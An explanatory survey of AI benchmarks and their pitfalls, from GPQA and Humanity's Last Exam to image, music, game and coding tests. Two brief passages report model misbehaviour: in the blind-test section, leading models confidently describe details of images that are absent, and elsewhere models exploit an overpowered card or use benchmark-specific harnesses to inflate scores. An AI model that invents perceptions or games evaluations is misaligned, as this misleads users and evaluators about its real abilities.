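Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's multiple-choice questions, and skilled people from other fields tried to answer them with full use of the web. These outsiders scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 questions that two specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. No AI system was used to select the questions, so low early scores on GPQA cannot come from removing questions that a particular model could answer. The launch score in the table is GPT-4's result on the main set of 448 questions.

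GPQA Diamond is now saturated as well. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, dropped it from its combined index of model ability in September for that reason. Even Gemma 4 31B, a downloadable model, scores 84.3% according to Google and 86% according to Artificial Analysis (2026), far above the specialists' 70% or so. The two measurements differ by three or four questions, so small differences between leading models on this test mean very little.

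### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). They did so because models had passed 90% on MMLU, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of their paper. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions submitted questions, competing for a $500,000 prize pool. Epoch AI describes HLE as 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects that require graduate-level or highly specialised knowledge and can't be answered quickly by searching the internet. Scale Labs reports that 24% are multiple choice and 14% require understanding a diagram or figure.

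The organisers tried each submission on several leading models and generally rejected it if the models got it right. This selection produced much of the result Scale AI announced, that models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. Its effect also shows in how low some scores were. If each multiple-choice question had five options, guessing on those alone would earn about 5% of the total. The lowest-ranked model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), a leaderboard for the questions without images, scored 2.6%, as one might expect if the wrong options were ones that models tend to choose.

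Scores on the same leaderboard are evidence that the questions were also hard for models not used to filter them. The organisers collected the questions in the autumn of 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, too late to be used in the filtering. R1 scored 8.6%. The best score in April 2025 was 18.6%.

Scores then rose by 30 percentage points in a single year, according to Stanford HAI. Some of the earliest gain may come from the recovery effect described above, but that effect is limited. Even a new model whose mistakes were unrelated to those of the filtering models would score only as high as it would on an unfiltered set, and R1's 8.6% suggests that the benefit was small in practice.

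In 2026 the two organisations issued HLE-Diamond, a cleaned and revised version with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) published its first results on 27 October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 37%.

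| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

The two leaders tie on reasoning, so Opus 5.5's lead comes entirely from knowledge questions, where both models also have more room to improve. Better reasoning may help little with an obscure fact that a model never learned, and the models had no web search or other tools on this test.

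HLE-Diamond scores are not directly comparable with older HLE scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that the company previously used the full exam's 2,158 text-only questions, whereas 272 of the new set's 1,000 questions include images. The company grades models that cannot accept images on all 1,000 questions but gives them only the text, so a model that answered every text-only question correctly would score about 73%, plus whatever it could guess on the rest. Treating the scores of 18.6% in April 2025 and 68% in October 2026 as one trend would mix real progress with the effects of cleaning and a different choice of questions.

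A newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November and took first place on Artificial Analysis' combined index with 65 points, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Opus 5.5 had led in October with 58. HLE-Diamond makes up only a tenth of the index, so readers can't infer the new model's score on that exam from the seven-point gain. The highest published score on HLE-Diamond remains 68%.

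Easy questions can also separate strong models if the scoring requires consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and groups them into families of four related questions. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, which would normally count as saturation. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from questions about what a picture shows, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text questions.

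## Images, video and music

Most of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam* came from questions about pictures, even though image recognition has one of the longest records of progress in AI. The tasks have changed since the 2010s, when systems labelled photographs or found objects in them. General-purpose models now answer questions about diagrams, videos and recordings.

### Labelling photographs

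ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its best-known task, a system must name the object in a photo, choosing from 1,000 categories that include many breeds of dog. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photos for which the system's first guess matches the label. Top-5 error is the share for which none of its top five guesses matches. This more lenient measure helps with photos that show several things but have only one label.

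The human top-5 error rate usually quoted for ImageNet, 5.1%, comes from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that untrained people often failed because they did not know that a category existed. The organisers therefore relied on two annotators who had learned to recognise many of the categories and could see 13 example images of each as they worked. One annotator had an error rate of 5.1% and the other about 12.0%. GoogLeNet, a leading system of the time, had an error rate of 6.8% on the first annotator's images and 5.8% on the second's, so it was less accurate than the first annotator but more accurate than the second. The date at which AI passed people on ImageNet therefore depends on which annotator a chart uses as the human baseline.

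ImageNet has one of the oldest lines in Stanford HAI's chart of AI performance relative to humans, and the best systems now match or exceed the human baseline. Its labels limit what it can still measure. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, rechecked the images used for scoring and judged about 12% of the labels wrong. A third of the images needed more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 categories. With the new labels, top-1 accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for systems trained specifically to label images and by 5–6% for general-purpose models. General-purpose models had apparently lost marks for some correct answers under the old labels, and the specialised systems may have lost fewer because they had learned the labellers' habits.

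Choosing the most difficult images for a test increases the share with wrong labels. Suppose 120 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a system agrees with 90% of the right labels and none of the wrong ones. It fails on 208 images, so a test made of only those images would have 120 wrong labels, or 58%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that earlier systems got wrong, have a wrong label.

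COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft collection from 2014, also tests whether a system can find objects. The system draws a box around each object and names it. The scoring program divides the area that the system's box shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. If the boxes are the same size but the system's is shifted sideways by a tenth of its width, the result is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. COCO applies ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and this box passes seven of them.

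At each threshold, the program computes average precision, which is high if the system finds most of the objects and draws few wrong boxes. The final score averages this over the thresholds and 80 kinds of object. Slightly misplaced boxes can lower the score, so a system that scores 60 may miss fewer than 40% of objects. COCO has no standard human baseline, which may be why it does not appear in Stanford HAI's chart of AI performance relative to humans. Tests for self-driving cars use similar measures.

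### University exams with pictures

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023), released in November 2023, is roughly an image counterpart to the text benchmark MMLU. It contains about 11,500 questions in 30 university subjects, with pictures such as chemical structures, maps and sheet music. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 55.7%, while guessing would give about 24%. The "experts" on MMMU charts are 90 final-year students, three per subject, who each answered 30 questions in their own field with their textbooks open. Their reported scores are 76.2% for the weakest, 82.6% for the middle group and 88.6% for the best.

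A harder version, MMMU-Pro, followed in September 2024. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, removed many questions that models could answer without the picture and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. They also made a second copy of every question as a screenshot or photo, so that the model had to read the question from the image. OpenAI's GPT-4o lost points at every step:

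| Version | GPT-4o | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU (validation set) | 69.1% | 22.1% |
| Filtered questions, four options | 64.7% | 24.9% |
| Filtered questions, ten options | 54.0% | 12.8% |
| The same questions as screenshots | 49.7% | 12.4% |

GPT-4o's score fell 10.7 points when the number of options rose from four to ten, partly because it made fewer lucky guesses. If it knew 53% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score 64.7% with four options and 59% with ten, so fewer lucky guesses would explain just over half of the fall. The new wrong options probably explain much of the rest, since some were more tempting than the old ones.

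The human baseline for the new exam is an estimate, because nobody took the exam to provide one. The designers reused the students' old answers, replacing any that had no written working with a random choice from the longer list of options. The estimated score for the best students was 85.4% with ten options.

Current models have reached these levels. A Stanford HAI chart lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 88.2% on MMMU in February 2026, 0.4 points below the best students. However, the score comes from the testing company Vals AI, whose *MMMU Pro* (2026) describes the test as MMMU-Pro with four options. The chart thus compares the model's score on one set of questions with students' results on another, although the designers' estimate for the best students on the four-option version is also 88.6%. By September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 90.6%, and Vals AI stopped running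 the test because it was saturated. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* puts both OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 89%.

Fewer results are available for video tests. MVBench tests whether a model can follow motion and the order of events, and its best score in the 2026 AI Index is the 74.1% mentioned earlier. Video-MMMU uses 300 educational videos, averaging about eight minutes, to test whether a model can pick out details, understand the lesson and apply it to a new problem. People score 74.4%, and the best model in the index scores 66%. On a measure of how much watching the video improves answers, people get 33.1% and the best model, GPT-4o, gets 15.6%. About a third of the models did worse after the video than before. Both leaderboards list few recent models from the largest companies, so they are a poor guide to what AI could do with video in late 2026.

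### Reading a clock

Models that do well on university exams can fail at tasks most people find easy. ClockBench shows a model pictures of 180 analog clocks and asks 720 questions about them. Stanford HAI's figures from early 2026 allow a direct comparison:

| | University questions with pictures | Clock reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.7% | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9% | 8.9% |
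| People | 88.6% (best students) | about 90% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the best score on ClockBench in March 2026, at 50.6%. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, compared with one to three hours for models. An error that large suggests the model has confused the hands or is not reading them at all. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that GPT-5 answered "10:10" for more than a fifth of real clock photos, although few of the clocks in the test showed that time. Clocks and watches in advertisements usually show about ten past ten, so the model may have been giving the most common answer in its training data.

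Training models on clock images helps them read clocks only a little. Stanford HAI describes a study in which researchers trained models on 5,000 computer-generated clock images. The models improved on familiar styles of clock but not on real photos, distorted dials or thinner hands. When a model confused the hour and minute hands, it also got worse at judging which way they pointed.

The gap is closing quickly, however. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that the best model scored 13.3% when ClockBench came out in September 2025. The human baseline came from five people. A later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, put the best model at 39.4%. The frontier rose by about 37 points in six months, and the models of late 2026 may do considerably better than GPT-5.4.

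### Taking the picture away

A model can also answer some image questions without using the image. One MMMU question shows a diagram of a virus infecting a bacterium and asks for the five stages in order. Llama 3, a text-only model from Meta, replied that it could not see the image and then gave the right sequence, which it could have learned from a biology textbook.

In a blind test, researchers run an image test's questions without the images to see how much of the score remains. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five small models only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 image tests. The models got 51.2% right on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a test about science diagrams.

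MMMU-Pro filtered MMMU's questions with a blind test. Four text-only models answered each question ten times, and a question was removed if at least three of them usually got it right. Stronger models later still did well on the remaining questions without the images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions with four options. The model scored 76.0% with the images and 47.9% without them.

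When Asadi and colleagues removed the visuals from six tests, including two video tests, four leading models kept 70–80% of their normal scores on average. These percentages overstate how well the models did without the visuals because they include correct guesses. A model that guessed at random with and without the images would keep 100% of its score. After subtracting the 25% that guessing would give, GPT-5.1 kept 45% of its score on MMMU-Pro and Gemini 3 Pro kept 35%. Those shares are still large, given that MMMU-Pro's designers had tried to remove questions that could be answered without the images.

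The models rarely pointed out that the image was missing. In a separate test of 200 questions about absent images, leading models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. They also scored higher when the prompt didn't mention the missing image than when it told them to guess. Blind tests usually include an instruction to guess, so they may miss some questions that models can answer without the image.

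The clues can be too subtle for a person to notice. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it beat every leading model and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. It had learned patterns in how the designers wrote their questions, which would not help it diagnose a patient.

There are two main ways to filter the questions. Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that at least one of three models got right without the image, which left 428 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions. This filter is stricter than necessary. On a four-option test with no clues to the answers outside the images, three models guessing at random would still cause it to discard 58% of the questions. Yuan and colleagues instead ran each of their five models eight times per question and set a threshold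 for the average, usually 50%, so a single lucky guess had little effect. They removed 40.7% of the questions.

Filtering can change which model looks better, but mostly among models that were already close. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by eight points before the strict filter and trailed it by about one afterwards. With only 428 questions left, a one-point gap could easily be chance, but the loss of the eight-point lead is harder to explain that way. Yuan and colleagues compared 27 models with a much wider range of ability. They also removed questions that were too easy or faulty, and only 15.7% of MMMU's questions survived all three filters. The order of the models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98), so blind answering distorts the level of a score more than the broad ranking.

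### Questions about music

Early music tests covered narrower tasks. In tagging, a system attaches labels such as "jazz" or "violin" to a recording. In transcription, it writes down the notes, and a note usually counts as correct if it has the right pitch and starts within 50 milliseconds of the real one. MARBLE, a 2023 suite, covers a range of such tasks. It tests what a music model has already learned by leaving the model unchanged and training a small classifier on the model's internal representation of each recording.

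Music evaluation has shifted toward multiple-choice questions as language models have begun to accept audio. MuChoMusic has 1,187 such questions about 644 tracks, according to *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025). *MMAU* (2024) has more than 10,000 questions about music, speech and other sounds, and its successor, *MMAU-Pro* (2025), has 1,618 questions on music.

Models could answer many questions in a music benchmark without hearing the audio, the same flaw found in vision benchmarks. Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Are you really listening?*, gave the MuChoMusic questions to 11 text-only models. Eight scored above 50%, and the best reached 56.4%, where guessing would score 25%. One of the eight, Llama 3 8B, beat OpenMU, a music model that other researchers had built by adding audio to Llama 3 8B. For one question, the models had to identify the instrument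 that starts a piece, choosing from synthesizer, "rueful tune", acoustic guitar and vocals. A larger Llama model ruled out "rueful tune" because it isn't an instrument, reasoned that guitars often open folk and pop songs, and correctly chose acoustic guitar.

Zang and colleagues kept the questions and replaced the wrong options. For each question they measured how much probability a text-only model gave to the wrong options together:

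$$\text{PI} = \frac{p_{\text{text}}(\text{wrong options})}{p_{\text{text}}(\text{all options})}$$

The perceptual index of a four-option question is 0.75 if the question contains no clues to the answer. The researchers had a language model write many plausible wrong answers and kept those with the highest probability, which raised the average index to 0.861. Text-only models then scored at about chance level. Because 0.861 is above 0.75, the new options not only remove clues but also mislead models that rely on the text. An audio model that hears part of the music but shares the text-only models' assumptions may therefore get a score that understates how well it hears.

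Expert authors have not solved the problem. For Weck, Puentes and colleagues (2026), in *HumMusQA*, three music theorists wrote 320 questions about recordings and answered one another's questions to find ambiguous ones. The researchers then replaced the recordings with random noise or removed the audio altogether. After subtracting chance, the music models kept a larger share of their scores than the vision models did on MMMU-Pro:

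| Test and model | Normal score | Blind score | Share kept after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 35% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 45% |
| HumMusQA, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 64.3% | 46.2% (noise) | 54% |
| HumMusQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.9% | 42.7% (text only) | 57% |

The table shows that the best score on HumMusQA, 64.3%, overstates the model's listening ability. When Weck and colleagues shuffled the answer options four times, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer every time to only 35% of the questions. The table does not prove that music tests are worse, because the models differ in age and size.

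Noise is an unusual input and may confuse a model in ways unrelated to music. *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) therefore pairs each question with an unrelated recording from the same collection. The researchers applied this control to MusicQA, a test with free-form answers, and concluded that good models could not be distinguished from bad ones by comparing the wording of their answers with a reference answer.

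*PitchBench* (2026) tests hearing more directly, by asking five leading audio models to identify the pitch of sounds. It warns that multiple-choice questions can hide a model's failure to do so. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that results on PitchBench varied sharply with the sound and the format of the answer. As with the clock result, a model may discuss the style of a piece fluently and still misidentify its notes. *PianoBench* (2026), released in November, includes the blind test in the benchmark. Models answer its 250 questions with no music, with the notes written as text, and with audio, and the paper reports the change from the no-music score.

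These improvements make progress harder to chart. ImageNet scores span more than a decade, while each of these music tests covers only a year or two, and new models often have scores on the latest test but not on earlier ones. The 56.4% that a text-only model scored on MuChoMusic and the 64.3% that an audio model scored on HumMusQA do not show a trend, because the two tests use different questions.

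### Scoring generated music

Generated music has no answer key, so researchers often measure how closely a set of generated clips resembles a set of real ones. Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues (2018), in *Fréchet Audio Distance*, adapted the method from image generation. A neural network trained on sounds first turns each clip into a list of numbers, its features. The method then fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of the real clips and another to those of the generated clips, and measures the distance between the two:

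$$\text{FAD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated clips, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the features vary. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula becomes the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If real clips have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and generated clips have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the distance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. A lower distance is better. A system that produced the same good clip every time would do badly on the second term.

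The distance correlates only moderately with listeners' judgements. Kilgour and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52, against 0.39 for the best older measure, but they used recordings they had distorted artificially. For the output of modern text-to-music systems, the correlation with listeners' preferences is weak, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026).

The distance also depends on how researchers calculate it. Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation*, showed that it can be misleading if there are too few clips, if the network's features suit music badly or if the real recordings are poor. To correct for the number of clips, they computed the distance at several sample sizes and extrapolated to an infinite sample. Scores from papers that use different networks or reference recordings are still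 not comparable. The distance also doesn't measure whether a clip matches the listener's request, so researchers usually report other measures with it.

Listening contests avoid some of these problems by asking people directly. *Music Arena* (2025) introduced a live contest where listeners compare two tracks made from the same written request. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar contest from Artificial Analysis, which adjusts the tracks to a similar loudness and removes information about who made them. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings like the Elo ratings used in chess. In September 2026, StepAudio 3 Music was rated 1105 and ranked fourth among the systems shown for songs with vocals.

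Such a rating measures how likely a system is to beat the others in the contest, so it does not show how close AI music is to the work of human musicians. Lyrics may also affect the votes, since each system in the Artificial Analysis contest writes its own.

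## Games

The rules of a game determine how well a player did, so researchers need no answer key or listeners' votes. Some games award points, so researchers can compare an AI system's score with a person's. Others produce only a winner, so researchers calculate a rating from the results of many matches.

### Points on the Atari console

The best-known test scored in points is a set of 57 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Scores vary enormously between games, so researchers convert them with the human-relative formula, which sets the score from random button presses at 0% and a professional games tester's score at 100%. The tester practiced each game for about two hours, and expert players' records are often many times higher than the tester's scores.

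To summarise all the games, researchers take the mean or the median, and the two can differ widely. Here is an imaginary system on five invented games:

| Game | Random play | Human tester | System | Human-relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| B | 100 | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| C | 20 | 70 | 60 | 80% |
| D | 200 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 120% |
| E | 1 | 31 | 1,501 | 5,000% |

The mean is 1,060%, more than ten times human level, although the system loses to the tester on three of the five games. The median is 80%. Game E dominates the mean because the tester scored only 30 points more than random play, so every extra 30 points adds 100%. The same thing happens in real games such as Breakout, where random play earns about 2 points and the tester earned about 30, so a score of 800 comes out at roughly 2,800%.

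The median also doesn't reflect how low the lowest scores are. If the system's scores on games A and B fell to 0%, the median would still be 80%. Some researchers therefore cap each game's score at 100% before taking the mean. The capped mean is 76% here and can reach 100% only if the system at least matches the tester on every game.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the systems behind the main milestones. The table converts the number of video frames each one saw into playing time at normal speed:

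| System | Year | Play per game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 38 days | Over 75% of the tester's score on 29 of 49 games |
| Rainbow | 2017 | 38 days | Median of 223% on 57 games |
| MuZero | 2019 | About 11 years | Above the tester on 51 of 57 games |
| Agent57 | 2020 | About 42 years | Above the tester on all 57 games |
| MEME | 2022 | About 75 days | Above the tester on all 57 games |

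MuZero beat Agent57 on both the mean (5,662% against 4,766%) and the median (2,382% against 1,933%), even though it scored below human level on six games. Agent57 led on the capped mean, with 100% against about 90%.

These scores alone also don't show the change in practice time. Agent57 needed decades of play to outscore a person who had practised for two hours, and MEME cut that by a factor of about 200. In 2021, after two hours of play on each of 26 of the games, EfficientZero had a median score across them slightly above the tester's.

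### Ratings in chess and Go

The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, turns wins and losses into a number. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and the difference between two ratings predicts a player's average result:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\text{opponent} - \text{player})/400}}$$

If a player rated 1800 meets one rated 1600, the exponent is −0.5 and the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.316), or 0.76. After the game, the player's rating changes by a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a multiple of 20, the stronger player gains 4.8 points for a win and loses 15.2 for a defeat.

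IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. It won 28 and drew 72, scoring 64 points out of 100, which corresponds to a rating gap of 100 points. Go took longer than chess, with DeepMind's AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016. Superhuman Go programs have been openly available since 2017, according to *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a post by the competitive Go player TuesdayBornWhale (2025).

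The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it. DeepMind gave its Go program AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5185 in 2017, and the highest rating any person has reached in chess is 2882, but the two numbers are not on the same scale. Chess programs now play mostly against each other, so their ratings are only loosely tied to human ones.

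A single number can also hide a serious weakness. In 2022 researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and the attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Amateurs could easily beat the attacking program, though KataGo easily beats amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can represent a cycle like this, in which each of three players beats one of the others.

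These records are weak evidence of general ability, because each came from a system trained for that game. DeepMind used the same learning method for all 57 Atari games but trained Agent57 separately on each. AlphaZero also used the same method for chess and Go, with a separate network for each game.

Amber Eye is a recent engine for Slay the Spire, a game in which the player builds a deck of cards while climbing a tower. In *Amber Eye*, 8e9f describes training the engine from scratch on a desktop computer for about a month, during which it played 13.8 million games. It then won 90 of 100 runs with one of the game's characters at the highest difficulty. The best general-purpose model wins about 20% of runs at that difficulty, though it can also write software and answer questions about law.

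### General models learn to play

General-purpose models usually receive a game as text or screenshots and reply with a move. Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, opened its Game Arena for such models in August 2025 with a chess tournament. The models could not consult a chess program, and a model forfeited the game if it failed to give a legal move in four attempts. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. Kaggle added poker and the party game Werewolf in early 2026.

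Other chess leaderboards also use Elo ratings. In April 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed Gemini 3 Pro as the leader of one with 1810 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the leader of another with 1869. These ratings can't be compared directly because they come from separate tables. Within one pool, the same gap would give the newer model an expected score of 58%. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* avoids this problem by counting correct answers on 100 new positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish.

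Video games also require long sequences of decisions. BALROG, a suite from 2024, combines six games, from simple grid worlds to NetHack, a very hard dungeon game. The best models of the time made about a third of the possible progress on average, but under 2% in NetHack. VideoGameBench, from 2025, uses popular games from the 1990s, and the best model completed less than 1% of the benchmark.

Models have improved quickly since then, at least on Slay the Spire. Chen (2026), in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, introduced SpireClimb, a test in which models play the game by operating a computer. Leading models went from barely beating the game to winning over 90% of runs at the easiest setting within six months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the details:

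| Game and setting | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Top human players (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, easiest | 98% | not given | not given |
| Original, hardest | 17% | 20% | 85% |
| Sequel, hardest | 35% | not given | about 95% |

The sequel came out in 2026, so models had seen much less about it during training. Their results on it suggest that they do more than recall advice about the original. Astra had a higher win rate on the sequel, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so the higher rate is not a sign of better play.

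### Learning a board game by playing it

*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests whether a model gets better with practice. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. In the current version of the test, a model plays the same opening segment ten times and can take notes. Its score is the number of objectives it completes in the better of its last two attempts, up to a maximum of 21. The model has to discover the objectives for itself.

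In the first results, published in July in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models' scores stayed flat over as many as 30 attempts, far below the 20 objectives of an experienced player. Much of the trouble came from "fatigue", which shortens each in-game day by removing cards from the player's deck. Random play lost 3.5 cards per round, leading models 2.1 and the expert about 0.6, so the expert got about 15 rounds a day and the models fewer than eight.

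Epoch AI then recruited 15 people, 13 of whom stayed in the study, and paid them to play under similar conditions. The best scored 21. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page about the researcher who works on the test, reports that in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human participant had used the same card. Epoch AI has since banned the card for models, but the human scores predate the ban, so the top human score on the chart was achieved under easier rules than new models face.

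To separate learning from initial skill, Epoch AI compares a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it gets only two. The July finding was that models did not learn, but by October practice helped Claude Opus 5.5 complete five more objectives in one setting and helped other leading models complete two or three more. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

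### ARC-AGI-3

The 135 games in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) are even less familiar. They are new and come without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge of the world would help as little as possible.

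The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level, the foundation divides a human baseline number of actions by the number the player took, and squares the result. Thinking and note-taking don't count as actions. A player that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. So the leading models that scored below 1% in March 2026 may have completed more than 1% of the levels.

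The human baseline comes from 458 members of the public, who each had one attempt at a game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people beat each one. But the published results for the 25 public games add up to only 145 wins in 342 attempts, or 42%. The baseline for a level was originally the second-best player's number of actions and is now the median number among players who completed it. A score of 100% therefore means finishing every level about as efficiently as the people who succeeded, which is well beyond what a typical participant managed.

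The record rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held it at 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, until Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The test still distinguishes among other models, since ARC Prize also listed GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.4%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.4% and Grok 4.7 at 10.1% by the end of that month.

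### The same model with a different memory

Part of Astra's jump came from its agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions so that it can build on earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

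| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At low effort, the harness changed the score by about 80 points. With its reasoning preserved, Astra did almost equally well at every effort setting, so most of its failures in the standard harness probably came from losing its earlier reasoning. Preserving the reasoning also cut the cost at maximum effort from about $26,000 to $17,000. In that setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

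The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, while the Provider Adapter is closer to how customers would use the model. The increase from Opus 5's 30.2% to Astra's 99.9% may therefore reflect better memory as well as a better model. Astra's 62.7% is probably the fairer comparison, since ARC Prize didn't report results for both harnesses until Astra.

In July, after Opus 5 took the record, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol could beat it with a newer interface and two extra settings. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, replied that general settings available to all customers were acceptable but harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" were not, The Decoder reported.

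Custom harnesses can be very effective. Tycho, an agent that builds and tests a working model of each game's rules, scored 100% on the public games in July, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. That was five weeks before Astra's result, but developers can study the public games in advance, while the official scores come from unpublished games.

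## Coding

Most coding benchmarks check programs automatically with unit tests, small programs that run the new code with known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. This works better than comparing the code's text with a reference solution, because two correct programs can look very different.

### Single functions

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, which became the standard coding test for several years. It has 164 short Python problems, with about eight unit tests each. One problem asks for a function that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, counting from zero, so the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on much of GitHub, a code-sharing site that already held solutions to many published problems.

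A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a score has to state how many attempts the model gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it for one problem, researchers generate $n$ samples, count the number $c$ that pass, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

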